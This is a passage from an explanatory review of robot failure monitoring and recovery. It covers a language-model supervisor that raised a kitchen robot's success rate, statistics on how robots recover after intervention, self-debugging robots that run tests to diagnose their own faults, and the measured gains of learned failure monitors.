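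With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the supervisor, success over 200 scenes rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. The supervised robot completed 37 of the 85 scenes where the policy alone had failed, and failed in 11 of the 115 where the policy had succeeded. Some of these changes were luck, since a control version that only repeated the original instruction at regular intervals gained 17 scenes and lost 19, for a success rate of 56.5%. The supervised robot completed 30 scenes where the control failed, and the control completed two where the supervised robot failed.

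The supervisor also made false inferences. In one scene, it apparently mistook steady work for a stall and told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

### Recovery as the bottleneck

Shen and colleagues found that most of their system's failures came after it had intervened. It had intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that neither the policy alone nor the supervised robot completed. In a separate set of runs with a different supervising model, they traced 35 failed attempts at a skill, such as a grasp. After the system intervened, the robot recovered in 11 cases and did not in 22, and the other two were unclear.

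When the model only reworded the instruction, 19 of 31 runs succeeded, compared with 20 of 65 when it took over the robot. Takeovers usually followed harder failures, so these figures don't show that taking over is the worse method. Rewording cannot give a policy a skill it lacks, and after a takeover the policy has to continue from the position where the model left the robot. In five cases it then failed to find or select its target.

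Shen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Soddy, Ganesan and others, *Predictable Before Action, Resistant to Correction*. It predicted the failures of a policy called MemoryVLA early, but none of the four interventions it tried reliably raised the success rate. These results are compatible because a pattern inside the network may show that a grasp will miss but not which other grasp would work.

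The better a policy already is, the less room a supervisor has for mistakes. Let b be the policy's success rate alone, r the share of its successes that survive supervision, and s the share of its failures that supervision rescues. The new success rate is

br + (1 − b)s

The kitchen system kept 90.4% of successes and rescued 43.5% of failures. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, those rates would reduce success to 88%. If the policy failed only once in 1,000 attempts, a supervisor with the same rescue rate could spoil no more than about one success in 2,300 without lowering the overall success rate. A stronger policy would probably keep more of its successes, because the supervisor would have less reason to intervene. On the simplest tasks, where the policy alone succeeded 82% of the time, the system kept 97% of those successes.

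Supervision was also slow. Each run needed an average of 71 requests to the model, and waiting for the answers took up 87% of the running time. These delays would matter more in a real kitchen, where a pan keeps heating while the robot waits, than in a simulation that can be paused.

A written record of what has happened can also help a robot recover, and it takes fewer resources. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (*Explicit Language Memory*, 2026) describes a real robot that can note in words that it has not secured an object, reopen its gripper and try again. Without the record, the robot could remain stuck until time ran out. The evidence for this benefit comes from logs of individual runs.

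### Robots that test their own faults

A robot can't tell from an alarm alone which of several possible causes set it off. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Self-Debugging Robots*, built a robot that runs experiments on itself to find the cause. Its software contains a graph that links possible faults to the parts they affect, and those parts to checks that would reveal the faults. When a check fails, the robot lists the faults that could explain it and looks for an action that would separate them. The best test involves about half the candidates, so that either result eliminates about half of them. Four ideal tests are enough to single out one fault among the ten in the robot's graph.

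In their first demonstration, the researchers blocked the depth camera on the robot's head. The robot then perceived obstacles everywhere and could not reach its destination, although its wheels were working normally. It diagnosed the problem as follows:

1. It raised its gripper in front of its face. The camera did not detect the marker on the gripper, so either the camera or the arm could be at fault.
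2. It moved the gripper in front of its lidar, which registered the obstruction. The arm was therefore working.
3. The camera could still be either blocked or broken, and no available test could tell these apart. The robot had a remedy only for a blocked camera, so it swept its arm across its face. This cleared the obstruction, and it drove on.

Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R had also detected a conflict without identifying which part was wrong, but their software resolved it with a fixed rule. In another demonstration, Thierauf and Scheutz's robot stopped using its rangefinder, a lidar, as Hakuto-R had, but only after a test had ruled out a camera fault and an attempt to remove an obstruction had failed. It then drove more slowly. When the researchers pressed its emergency stop, it could not move to run any tests, so it called for help.

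The method needs time and a safe place to experiment, which a falling lander does not have. Engineers must also supply the graph of possible faults and remedies, and the researchers built most of theirs by hand. If a fault were missing from the graph, the robot would have to choose among wrong explanations, as the car did with the sofa. Because the graph describes hardware and software components, it would not help with a policy that has learned to choose a bag by the camera's position. The researchers tested the method in four situations and reported no success rate.

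### The gains that survive

None of these studies counted injuries or damage prevented, so the case for learned monitors rests on earlier warnings, lower costs and more completed tasks. The evidence supports some of those gains. FIPER's time-weighted accuracy was clearly better than the clock's for stacking blocks and folding rope, and the clock's was not significantly better on any task. Among runs still going at the quarter mark, FIPER was also modestly better than chance at sorting and stacking.

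Camera images may contribute less to such warnings than designers hope. On 1,248 new simulated runs, Li and colleagues compared a monitor that used the robot's state and movements with one that also used images. The images raised AUROC by 0.0035, far below the 0.02 they had set in advance as a worthwhile gain. This does not mean that vision was useless, because the robot's movements can already reflect what the policy saw.

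When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the policy so that it failed more often, the monitor modelled on SAFE reduced the number of resets per completed task in three of six tests. The largest reduction was about 0.04, in a test where 34% of attempts failed. Replacing the full reset with the scripted recovery cut the overhead from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor clearly did better than leaving the stronger policies alone.

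The kitchen system has the best evidence of a practical benefit, because Shen and colleagues measured completed tasks and included a control. They developed its rules with the Xiaomi policy, but the same rules also raised the success of four other policies by 8 to 10 percentage points on 50 scenes, and only one of those policies' 59 earlier successes became a failure. All of these tests were in simulation. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia Pinel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vision-language model trained to detect failures consistently improved a real arm's performance on three new tasks, especially when conditions changed. The paper also shows a run in which the model judged a failed grasp successful, so it would not have prompted another attempt.
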